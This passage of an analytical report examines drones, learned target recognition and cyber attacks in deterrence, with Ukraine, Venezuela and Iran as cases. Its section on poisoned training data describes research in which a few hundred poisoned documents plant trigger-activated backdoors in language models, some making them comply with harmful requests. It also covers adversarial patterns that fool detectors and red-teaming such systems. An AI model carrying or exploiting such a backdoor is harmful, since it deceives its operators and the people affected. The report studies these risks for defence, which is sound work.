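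Both armies have also relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. It lets an operator control a drone beyond the horizon, and according to The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*, Russian forces put unregistered terminals on drones partly because the link resisted jamming. The resistance has limits: heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* mentions reports that Russia has been able to disrupt Starlink extensively for about a year. (Cyber attacks can cut satellite links too, as the attack on the Viasat network in 2022, covered in a later section, showed.)

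Starlink has also failed without enemy action. In July 2025 an internal software failure caused an outage of almost two and a half hours. The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that Starlink was down "across the entire front". Crews flew combat missions without video during the outage.

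Another outage in August 2025 halted a US Navy test. Jalopnik's *Global Starlink Outage Tanked U.S. Navy Drone Boat Test* (2026) reports that the Navy lost control of 24 autonomous boats, and RBC-Ukraine adds that they drifted off California for an hour. Although the boats were called autonomous, they all depended on Starlink, an outside service.

SpaceX can also cut off users deliberately. After a Russian drone reached central Kyiv in late January 2026, the company imposed a speed limit on terminals and then blocked every unregistered one. DroneXL (2026) reports that Russian battlefield communications collapsed within hours and that Ukraine seized more than 300 square kilometres over the next three weeks. Other factors may have contributed to the advance, but few cyber attacks are reported to have affected a front line as much.

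In October, Ukrainian forces found that their drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, could no longer fly faster than about 160 kilometres per hour. They use these drones to ram Russian jet-powered attack drones and to hit targets up to 125 miles behind the front. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that the cap halved the speed of some drones, and that two soldiers said it was still in force in mid-November. *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (Euronews, 2026) reports that some air-defence units nevertheless said they were stopping around 80 percent of jet-powered drones.

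Nobody has accepted responsibility for the cap. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says SpaceX imposed it without warning at the White House's request. The Ukrainian news site h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026) records denials by President Trump, the Secretary of State and the Secretary of Defense, while Musk said the decision belonged to the US government. President Zelensky said SpaceX denied that any restriction existed and blamed a technical problem.

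A supplier's fears can limit what an army can threaten. Fortune (2023) recounts that in September 2022 Musk refused Ukraine's request for Starlink support in an attack on Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, because he feared a Russian nuclear response. In effect, Russia's nuclear weapons helped deter a conventional attack by influencing a businessman in a third country. Fortune (2026) reports that Ukraine could use Starlink on its own territory, including the occupied regions, but still faced restrictions inside Russia.

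The supplier also affects an opponent's estimate of whether the force will work. In the earlier model, the challenger attacks a conventional force if it thinks the chance that the force works is below 0.4. Suppose a drone force works with probability 0.6 while its satellite link is on, and not at all without it. The challenger will then attack if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the supplier will cut the link, because 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. It can estimate that chance without secret access, from press reports of disputes between the supplier and its customer.

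### Flying without a radio link

Some drones replace the radio link with an optical fibre that unreels as they fly. The fibre carries the operator's orders and the drone's video, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones now make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Their range cannot exceed the length of the fibre.

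For longer flights, Russia has put cameras and mesh networks on its attack drones. In a mesh, each drone can relay signals for the others, so losing one connection need not cut off the group. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russia uses this method for precise strikes on Kyiv. But the drones still transmit, which gives defenders signals to detect and jam.

Onboard navigation and target tracking can let a drone reach its target without any external signal. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said in a September speech that some small drones in Ukraine use computer vision to keep flying towards their targets after losing GPS or their control link (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*). A Ukrainian presidential adviser says in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous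 Shahed Drones* that jamming over Kyiv blocks Shahed attack drones that rely on GPS or radio, but that autonomous ones still hit the city.

Designers still have to decide what a drone should do when its link fails, and every choice gives an enemy some opportunity.

| Programmed response | Benefit to the owner | Opportunity for the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Turn back | The drone may survive | Jam it on and off until its fuel runs out |
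| Circle and wait | The link may return | Shoot it down, or keep jamming |
| Land | The drone may suffer little damage | Capture and study it |
| Continue to the target | Jamming does not stop the attack | Deceive its sensors or exploit its software |

A drone that continues its mission when jammed is the most useful for deterrence by denial, because the attacker cannot count on jamming to stop it. But while it is jammed, its owner cannot call it back. A drone flying 200 kilometres at 160 kilometres per hour takes 75 minutes to arrive. If the two governments agree on a ceasefire half an hour after launch, a drone that remains jammed will still attack 45 minutes later.

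For decades, states have based deterrence on ballistic missiles, which leaders know they cannot recall after launch. Leaders may launch drones earlier in a crisis, to watch an enemy or to show resolve, because they expect to be able to recall them. If jamming then cuts the link, a drone sent as a warning but programmed to continue its mission could attack without anyone ordering it to at that moment.

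If a drone's software mistakes a bus for a tank, a remote pilot who sees the error can call off the attack as long as the link works. Without a link, the drone acts on the software's classification, which an enemy may be able to manipulate (see the next section). An owner can limit the damage by restricting where and for how long a drone may attack on its own, but these limits also rely on software and on the drone knowing its position.

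### A flaw common to 1,000 drones

Large fleets seem to protect against all these failures, since losing a few drones hardly matters. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). Such a fleet could deter by denial if an invader expected enough of the drones to reach its ships and troops.

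If a state has 1,000 drones and each fails independently with probability 0.1, on average 900 will work. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so the number that work will nearly always be between 870 and 930. The chance that fewer than 850 work is below one in a million. A shared flaw undermines this reasoning, as the earlier example of 100 drones showed, and a larger fleet does not help.

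If the only danger is instead a 10 percent chance of a flaw shared by every drone, the average is again 900, but the state has a 10 percent chance of losing them all. Buying another 9,000 of the same model would not reduce that chance. The Starlink outages show that such failures happen, although the flaw was in a shared service, not in the drones.

Using several designs can reduce the risk, but only if the state has drones to spare. The next table divides the 1,000 drones equally among one, two or four designs. Each design has an independent 10 percent chance of a flaw that grounds every copy. The defence fails if too few drones remain.

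| Number of designs | Chance of failure if the defence needs 500 drones | Chance of failure if it needs 600 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 5% |

If the defence needs 500 drones, two designs are a tenth as likely to leave it short as one, because either design alone is enough. If it needs 600, two designs are worse than one, because a flaw in either leaves only 500. Four designs are better than one in both cases. These figures also assume that the designs have nothing important in common, since four designs that use the same satellite service are no safer than one if that service fails.

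### Whether cheap fleets can be more robust

A few expensive aircraft can share a flaw as easily as 1,000 cheap ones, and their owner cannot replace them quickly. Iran got a chance to study the RQ-170's materials and hardware after the loss of a single aircraft. A state loses less when an enemy captures a cheap drone, and it can afford to buy several kinds and change them often. Caine called for a "high-low mix" of weapons, which would also keep a force from relying entirely on either expensive or cheap ones.

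Fast updates strengthen the case for cheap drones. If an enemy finds one flaw a year that affects the whole fleet, and can use it for five weeks before an update removes it, the chance that it has a usable flaw on any given day is about 10 percent. If updates remove each flaw within half a week, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

A patient challenger would wait to attack until it had a flaw it could exploit. But an invasion takes weeks or months to prepare, and a flaw that lasts half a week will probably be gone before the army is ready. The challenger would therefore have to start preparing without knowing whether it would have a working flaw when it finished.

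These advantages depend on how the state runs its fleet, and would be lost if it tested patches as slowly as GAO found with larger weapons. The owner of cheap drones can take more risk with updates, because it can try one on 50 drones and lose them all without much harm. Sending an update to the whole fleet at once is more dangerous, since an enemy who had corrupted the update could disable every drone that received it. Updating the fleet in stages leaves some drones exposed to the old flaw for longer, but keeps some flying if the update is bad.

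## Fooling target recognition and other learned software

Frequent updates protect a fleet only if its owner can write a fix. A programmer can remove a default password or correct a coding error. But a drone that continues its mission after losing its radio link may choose its target with software trained on example pictures. An enemy may be able to fool such software even if its code contains no errors.

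### Why there may be no bug to patch

A conventional program follows rules that a developer wrote and can read. In machine learning, the developer writes a procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it gives the right answers on a large set of examples. In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) point out that developers can test and scrutinise the procedure, but cannot inspect the resulting behaviour as closely as they could inspect written rules. If a model has learned to recognise tanks partly by the churned mud around them, developers will not find that mistake by reading the code.

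Security engineers usually protect a system by limiting the inputs it accepts. Avin and Amadae note that this conflicts with autonomy, which needs many inputs. A target-recognition camera has to accept whatever is in front of it, and in a war the enemy controls much of what appears there.

Developers can retrain a model on the examples that fooled it. But Alice Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, warns that making AI more robust often reduces its performance, and that fixing one weakness may worsen another. (Formal verification, covered in a later section, needs an exact specification, and nobody has one for what a tank looks like.)

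### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

Simple disguise can be enough to fool detection software. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a trial from a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, was developing software to detect people approaching an infantry squad. The software was part of Squad X, a programme that DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes as meant to let squads work with AI and autonomous systems.

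A squad of Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to supply training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him. The software missed them because they didn't look like the walking people in its training data.

Eight people are a small sample. Even if the software had a 30 percent chance of detecting each Marine, independently of the others, all eight would have got through about 6 percent of the time. The Marines had also spent a week supplying the training data, so they knew more about the software than most enemies would. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and developers can now train on far more varied pictures. His broader point is that people facing a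 detector will keep inventing tricks it has not learned to recognize, as the Marines did in only a day and without a computer.

### Designing a pattern to fool a detector

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a learned model misreads it. During training, the pictures stay fixed while a computer adjusts the model until its answers are right. To make an adversarial example, an attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the picture until the answer is wrong. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, did this to hide cars from a detector that searches overhead images. In simplified notation, they looked for the printed pattern P that makes this quantity as small as possible:

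L(P) = S(P) + aN(P) + bV(P).

S(P) is the highest score, between 0 and 1, that the detector gives to any object in a picture containing the pattern. A low value means the detector finds no car. N(P) measures how far the pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce, and V(P) measures how abruptly the colour changes between neighbouring points. The weights a and b set how much printability and smoothness matter relative to deceiving the detector.

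The search starts from random colours and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers L. It uses hundreds of photographs and varies the pattern's size, angle and brightness so that the result might work outdoors. Finding the right direction requires the detector itself or a good substitute. Du and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, which is the worst case for the defender.

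### Printed patterns seen from the air

Du and colleagues then printed their patterns and filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The patterns lowered the detector's average scores by 25 to 80 percent. If the detector reports only cars that score at least 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still be found after a 25 percent reduction, to about 0.68, but missed after an 80 percent reduction, to 0.18. Results varied greatly with the setting. One roof pattern cut the score of a white car parked in the sun by about 70 percent in a side street, but another cut the same car's score by only 25 percent in a car park.

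In the 2021 experiment, strips laid on the ground around a car worked better than roof patterns when the researchers inserted them digitally into photographs, but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also found that strips worked better digitally. They suggest that strips do worse outdoors because they lose their alignment with the car, while a roof pattern moves with it. Their outdoor figures come from the 2021 experiment, so they do not independently confirm the outdoor result.

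Woo and Lee also tested random patterns to see how covering part of a car with an arbitrary pattern affects detection. The detector scored 56 percent on a standard accuracy measure with unaltered pictures, 20 percent with random roof patterns and 6 percent with optimised ones. By that measure, random patterns produced most of the loss. Du and colleagues did not include random patterns in their outdoor test, so their results don't show how much optimisation helped there.

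*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) found a much smaller effect under stricter conditions. The experiment used only colours that the team's printer could reproduce, kept each decal small enough for a flat panel on a vehicle, and compared it with a control of the same size. In simulation, the pattern itself added at most 2.6 percentage points to the attack's success rate against any of four object detectors, though it did better against some models that classify an image pixel by pixel. The printed decals had no detectable effect, but the physical test could rule out only a success rate above 13.3 percent. The simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so a modest effect may exist.

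A single printed pattern now looks less dangerous than it did in 2021. Shrestha and colleagues also cite tests of printed patches by Hartnett and colleagues, who concluded that the real threat to overhead detection may be lower than earlier work suggested.

### Obstacles on a battlefield

An enemy may not know which model a drone uses. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that adversarial camouflage often fails against a model it was not designed for. They designed camouflage against several models at once, and it outperformed earlier methods against detectors they had not used in the design. Keeping a model secret therefore gives only partial protection. An army that loses many cheap drones should also expect the enemy to recover the software from one of them.

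Distance and movement can make these patterns less reliable. At the resolution Shrestha and colleagues assumed, a pattern two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across, so the camera loses the pattern's fine detail. A moving drone also takes many pictures from different angles, and a pattern that works in one picture may fail in the next.

Other sensors make deception harder still, because printed colours do little to hide an engine's heat from a thermal camera or a vehicle's shape from radar. But extra sensors help only if the software uses their readings well, which the drone in the Texas spoofing test failed to do with its altimeter. Small, cheap drones may also carry only an ordinary camera.

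A person may notice what the software misses. According to *VFACamou* (2026), which proposes camouflage meant to deceive both drones and people, observers easily spot most adversarial patterns. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns closer to ordinary military camouflage but explicitly does not claim that they would hide anything in the field. A human check also depends on the radio link, which the enemy may jam.

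### Poisoned training data

An attacker may instead corrupt the examples from which a model learns. This data poisoning can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The strongest recent evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

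A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest models, that would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

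In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German, or to comply with harmful requests, after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, so an owner who keeps retraining a model on clean text may remove some backdoors without finding them.

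The figure of 250 does not apply to target recognition software, which learns from images and often from data that outsiders cannot edit. But an army that trains software to recognise enemy vehicles has to use pictures of them, and the enemy can influence how its vehicles look. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, lists manipulating the environment as one way to poison a military model. Saltini warns that poisoning could cause software to miss targets or classify friendly troops as hostile.

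Backdoors are particularly hard for the testers described earlier to find. A red team can prove that a weakness exists by stealing an administrator's password, but a poisoned model can pass every ordinary test because testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to use it.

### DARPA's tests of battlefield AI

SABER is a two-year DARPA programme to build a red team for battlefield AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations of these attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's programme summary, *SABER*, adds that nobody had demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, so the risk to deployed systems was largely unknown.

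In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the stored data or the links between them. SABER's red team may therefore combine physical deception with cyber attacks and jamming, as long as the AI fails as a result.

Bastian planned two nine-month series of exercises, each with four experiments. In the first series, an autonomous ground vehicle drives across difficult terrain while the red team tries to slow it down. The vehicle may use ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, laser ranging and radar. In the second series, a drone with an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one attempts reconnaissance and strike missions. The red team can use electronic warfare to cut off or hijack human control, then manipulate what the drone's sensors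 receive.

SABER's main score rises when an attack does more harm, takes less time to prepare or costs less. Bastian set a goal of raising it by 40 percent between the first and last experiments of each series. Cheaper and faster attacks could meet that goal without doing more damage, so a commander judging whether the vehicle is safe to use needs the separate figures for speed and mission failure.

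The programme also excludes language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), so its findings will reveal little about assistants that summarise intelligence or draft plans.

So far, only plans and contracts are public. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million award in February. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Some of SABER's work is classified, so the most useful results may never become public.

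### Two sides that cannot check

A defender cannot easily prove that its recognition software works. If it tests the software on 300 disguised vehicles and the software finds them all, the defender can be about 95 percent confident that the software misses fewer than one in 100, but only for disguises like those tested. On the sixth day of the Squad X experiment, the software could have detected every Marine in a walking trial without showing how well it would detect Marines who moved differently. Publishing test results to impress an opponent would also help that opponent by revealing which disguises the defender had considered.

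An attacker can test a disguise on a captured drone, but the defender may have changed its software since the capture. The attacker would learn more by testing the disguise against the defender's own patrols, but the drones would photograph the disguised vehicle. If a person or another sensor then revealed the vehicle, the defender could retrain its software on those pictures.

The earlier model shows how this affects the decision to attack. The challenger gains 100 if the defending force fails and loses 150 if it works. Suppose the force works with probability 0.9, or 0.2 if a disguise fools its drones. Attacking is then worth 50 on average with a disguise that works and −125 with one that does not. A challenger that is 80 percent sure of its disguise expects

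0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 125 = 15,

so it attacks. It could instead test the disguise first and attack only if the test succeeds. Let r be the chance that the defender notices the successful test, retrains its software and lets the challenger know. Testing first is then worth 0.8 × (1 − r) × 50, or 40(1 − r), which is less than 15 if r is above 0.625. Against an alert defender, this challenger does better to attack without a test, accepting a one-in-five chance that its disguise will fail.

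A challenger that is only 60 percent sure expects to lose 20 by attacking untested, so it waits. The defender's alertness therefore restrains a hesitant challenger but may push a confident one to attack without testing. To deter both, the defender has to lower their confidence to less than about 71 percent, where an untested attack is no longer worthwhile. It could use several recognition models and kinds of sensor, change them often, and publicize this without revealing the details. If the defender discovers a test and fixes the weakness in secret, the challenger may still attack and lose, because it doesn't know about the fix.

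Attackers and defenders are both likely to be overconfident. Disguise patterns that work on a screen often work less well outdoors, and defenders test their software only against tricks they have thought of. If both sides expect to win, neither has much reason to compromise.

Hiding tanks that are gathering for an invasion weakens deterrence by denial, but deception can also support deterrence, as in the earlier example of mobile nuclear missiles. Saltini mentions altered drone imagery that conceals a missile launcher. Whether this stabilises a crisis depends on whether the launcher is there to retaliate or to strike first.

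Saltini also fears that failures could spread through closely connected conventional forces and leave a state considering limited nuclear use to restore deterrence. She presents this as an extreme case. Misread pictures alone would not be enough to cause it, because a state that still had crewed aircraft, artillery and troops able to see the enemy for themselves would have other ways to respond. False data in nuclear warning systems, which a later section covers, could cause escalation more directly.

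## Cyber attacks at the start of wars in Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran

An army whose drones fail can still fight with troops and artillery, but only if its commanders can reach them. An attacker therefore has good reason to cut its opponent's communications in the first hours of a war. Russia tried this in Ukraine in 2022, and American officials say that US Cyber Command did something similar in Venezuela and Iran in 2026.

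### The attack on Viasat's modems

KA-SAT is a satellite that provides broadband internet in Europe. Its owner, the American company Viasat, sold the service through distributors, mainly to households. Vumetric's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack* (2022) reports that the Ukrainian military also used it heavily.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that modems in Ukraine started flooding the network with malicious traffic at about 03:02 UTC (05:02 in Kyiv) on February 24, 2022, as Russia's invasion was beginning. Engineers forced them offline, but others took their place, and ordinary modems struggled to stay connected. Starting at about 04:15 UTC, large numbers of modems across Europe disconnected over about 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect.

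Intruders entered through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once, which overwrote data the modems needed to connect. The attack did not damage the satellite. A factory reset could revive a modem, but replacing it was often quicker. Within five weeks, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors.

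The modems were in tens of thousands of separate buildings, but a single management network could disable them all. Most of the active modems in Ukraine failed, affecting several thousand customers. A similar shared flaw could ground a whole drone fleet.

Tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe also lost service. iiab.live's *Viasat hack* cites a Reuters report that the outage affected thousands of wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. The turbines kept generating power, but technicians could no longer monitor them remotely. An attack on Ukraine had disrupted energy equipment in a NATO country, and Russia could not have been certain how NATO would react.

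Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites a Washington Post report from late March in which American officials blamed the Russian military. The European Union publicly blamed Russia in May, more than two months after the attack. CFR's *Targeting of Viasat’s satellite broadband service* (2022) names the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, as the attacker.

### How much Ukraine's commanders lost

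The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) says the attack caused a loss of military communications at the start of the war. In mid-March 2022, Reuters quoted Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, describing a "huge loss in communications". But Zhora later told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood him, and that the army relied mainly on land lines and used the satellite service as a backup.

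Viasat also reported that the attack did not affect the government customers it served directly. These accounts can all be true. Some military units probably used ordinary modems from distributors, and a unit with no other link could have lost contact while the general staff kept its landlines. Neither Ukraine nor Viasat has published how many units lost contact or for how long.

Ukraine's army went on fighting and held Kyiv, so the attack did not break its command. Viasat largely stabilised its network within hours, but a disabled modem stayed useless until someone reset or replaced it, which a unit under fire might not manage for days. The attack achieved little because the army had other ways to communicate, and it soon received Starlink terminals as well.

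Russia coordinated its cyber attacks more closely with missile strikes later in 2022. In *Layered Ambiguity*, Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes how Russian military hackers timed power cuts to coincide with the strikes, then used data-wiping software to add to the damage. But she counts herself among the many researchers who found that cyber operations mattered less in the invasion than they had expected.

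### The blackout in Caracas

On January 3, 2026, American forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said afterwards that the city's lights were largely off "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Caine, the top US military officer, said that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had layered "different effects" to create a pathway for the helicopters.

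Many news reports concluded that hackers had blacked out Caracas during the Maduro raid. According to The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*, officials credit cyber operations with cutting the power and disrupting air-defence radar and handheld radios. Publicly, Cyber Command said only that it was "proud to support" the operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026).

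The visible damage suggests that physical attacks caused the power outages. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of bullet holes, wrecked equipment and fires at three electrical substations, one of them on a military base. Power-grid and military experts who examined the footage said this damage alone could explain the outages. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan engineer whose team works in the country, said only a few areas lost power, for a couple of hours. A pure cyberattack would probably have caused a shorter outage.

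Hackers may still have helped cut the power. Mark Montgomery, whose 2021 paper with Erica Borghard introduced the worry about hidden intruders, told CyberScoop that a cyber attack could have cut the power briefly to let more missiles through, with the missiles then doing lasting damage. He thought the grid was an easy target because it was old and poorly defended. But Patrick Miller, who runs a cybersecurity company, asked why anyone planning to shoot up the substations would also need a cyber attack.

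Venezuela's earlier blackouts make the cause of the one during the raid harder to establish. Hurel notes that a single dam supplies 70 to 80 percent of the country's electricity, and that a 2019 blackout reached at least 18 states. Maduro blamed the 2019 blackout on an American cyberattack, while most experts blamed decay and a fire that destroyed transmission lines. The condition of Venezuela's Russian and Chinese air defences before the raid is also unclear, so it is hard to tell why they did not respond that night.

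Electronic attack may explain much of the success. Hurel says the blackout involved jamming and graphite bombs, which short-circuit power lines, and that American aircraft may also have jammed the radars. The Jerusalem Post's *US Space Force weapons reportedly played key role against Venezuela, Iran* describes an October 2026 report that electromagnetic weapons were important in both campaigns. Hurel argues that even if hackers caused the blackout, it would not explain the raid's success, which depended on disabling the air defences. Jamming or bombing could have disabled them without a blackout.

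Officials have been more specific about espionage than about layering effects. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that intelligence from cyber operations had helped special forces find Maduro (Otto, 2026, *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*). He also credited the agency's cyber centre with a "flawless intelligence picture" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA cyber intelligence helped US forces capture Maduro, deputy director says*), though he was praising his own agency.

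### Air defences and phone networks in Iran

The best published evidence that a cyber attack stopped air defences from firing comes from the American bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Several officials told The Record that cyber operators helped prevent Iran from launching missiles at the bombers. The operators attacked a separate military system connected to the sites, through a device that the officials would not identify, so they did not have to break into systems inside the fortified sites. Montgomery and Borghard had warned of the same weakness in American forces. But the account comes from anonymous officials on the attacking side, and Iran may have failed to launch missiles for other reasons.

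On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger war, against Iran. Caine described the opening attack at a Pentagon briefing two days later (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, transcript). He said Cyber Command and Space Command were the "first movers", followed by more than 100 aircraft and by missiles from ships and ground launchers. American forces struck over 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Caine, the cyber and space operations had left Iran unable to see, coordinate or respond effectively.

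That claim was too broad. In the same briefing, Caine said that American and allied defences had intercepted hundreds of Iranian ballistic missiles and that attack drones remained a persistent threat. Some of Iran's air defences also survived. At a hearing in late April, Senator Jack Reed mentioned the rescue of the crew of an F-15 shot down over Iran that month (Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026)). The disruption may have made Iran fire fewer missiles or aim them less well, but Caine gave no figures to show this.

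He also did not separate the effects of hacking from those of jamming and bombing. A former cyber operator quoted in Breaking Defense's *Here’s how cyber could have been used to target Iran* (2026) doubted that hackers had disrupted Iran's air defences or early warning this time. The operator said that the United States had probably used up much of its access in operations in 2019, and that the 2025 strikes had already weakened the defences. The operator had no inside knowledge of the war, but losing access does make it harder to use the same method twice.

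Cyber espionage had a clearer effect. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Israel was monitoring nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras, one of which showed where senior officials' bodyguards parked. The cameras and hacked phone networks helped confirm that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was meeting officials at his compound. An Israeli strike then killed him. The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* adds that Israel and the United States disrupted phone service on his street so that anyone calling to warn the guards would get a busy signal.

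A human source also mattered. In RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, Hurel says that the CIA passed on information about Khamenei's location and that the allies changed the timing of the whole operation to use it.

About four hours into the attack, Iran shut down its internet. Uren notes that the government often does this to suppress dissent. MP-IDSA's *Cyber Operations in the Israel–US Conflict with Iran* says outside attacks probably made the blackout worse, which makes responsibility hard to assign. A shutdown can cut off intruders as well as ordinary users. Israeli sources told the Financial Times that surveillance of daily routines also becomes less useful once bombs fall and officials move to bunkers.

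### How long a window has to last

Uren concludes that superiority in cyberspace paid off handsomely for a surprise attack, but only for a few hours. Whether a few hours can tempt an attacker depends on how long the decisive part of the operation takes, as the earlier model shows. With the same gain of 100 and loss of 150, the challenger attacks if p, the chance that the force works, is below 0.4. Suppose p is 0.7 when the defender can communicate and 0.2 when it cannot. If a cyber attack blinds the defender for a share s of the decisive phase, and each hour matters equally, then

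p = 0.7 − 0.5s.

The challenger attacks if s is above 0.6. The table assumes that the blindness lasts four hours.

| Length of the decisive phase | Share spent blind | p | Expected result of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 100% | 0.20 | +50 |
| 5 hours | 80% | 0.30 | +25 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.45 | −12.5 |
| 3 days | 6% | 0.67 | −68 |

The cyber attack changes the decision only if the phase lasts less than 6 hours and 40 minutes. That may be enough time for a raid to seize a president, but not for an invasion.

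The cyber attack's reliability matters as much as its duration. If q is the chance that it works at the planned moment, then p for the three-hour raid is 0.7 − 0.5q, and the challenger must be more than 60 percent sure that the attack will work on time. Montgomery estimated that planners of the Caracas raid took months to find cyber targets and only days to prepare the physical ones. Hurel argues that bombing is more certain to work than cyber attacks.

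The model's least realistic assumption is that the defender recovers fully after four hours. An attacker can use those hours to destroy radars and command posts, which will still be out of action when the computers are working again. Caine credited the combined strikes in Iran with establishing local air superiority. A four-hour cyber operation could affect a war that lasts weeks if the opening attack does enough damage.

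### Whether cyber access tempted the attackers

The public evidence suggests that cyber attacks were secondary to force in all three campaigns. Force captured Maduro, killed Khamenei and decided the battle for Kyiv. Having cyber weapons could still have tipped an attacker's decision to go to war, but we would need to know what the attackers would have done without them to tell whether it did.

The United States would probably have attacked Venezuela and Iran even without cyber attacks. It was far stronger than either opponent, and Iran's air defences had already been damaged in 2025. If a challenger puts p at 0.15, lowering it to 0.05 does not change its decision, though it may save some pilots' lives. Russia had massed an army around Ukraine for months, so it seems very unlikely that access to a broadband company's modems persuaded it to invade.

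These campaigns therefore don't show that cyber access tempts states into wars they would otherwise avoid. They are also a poor test of that idea, because a much stronger state needs little extra incentive to attack. None of these attackers expected to lose without its hackers, so a better test would be an attack by a state that did.

The killing of Khamenei suggests a different temptation, to attack while a leader's location is known. Intelligence that he would be at his compound on a Saturday morning determined when the war began. It did not cause the war, since American forces had spent the previous 30 days moving into position, but it was a reason to attack immediately rather than wait. Leaders who know that an enemy can track their bodyguards may come to treat every crisis as a threat to their lives and act sooner themselves.

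Iran could still retaliate after the opening attack, but the threat of retaliation had not prevented it. Hegseth had described Iran's missiles and drones as a conventional shield for its nuclear ambitions, so American leaders expected retaliation, but they attacked anyway. Iran's hackers added little to the harm Iran inflicted. They wiped data at the American medical technology company Stryker, but CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* judged such operations unlikely to change the course of the war. After a preliminary peace deal in June, American officials expected Iranian cyber operations to continue (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say*).

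### What China, Russia and Taiwan could infer

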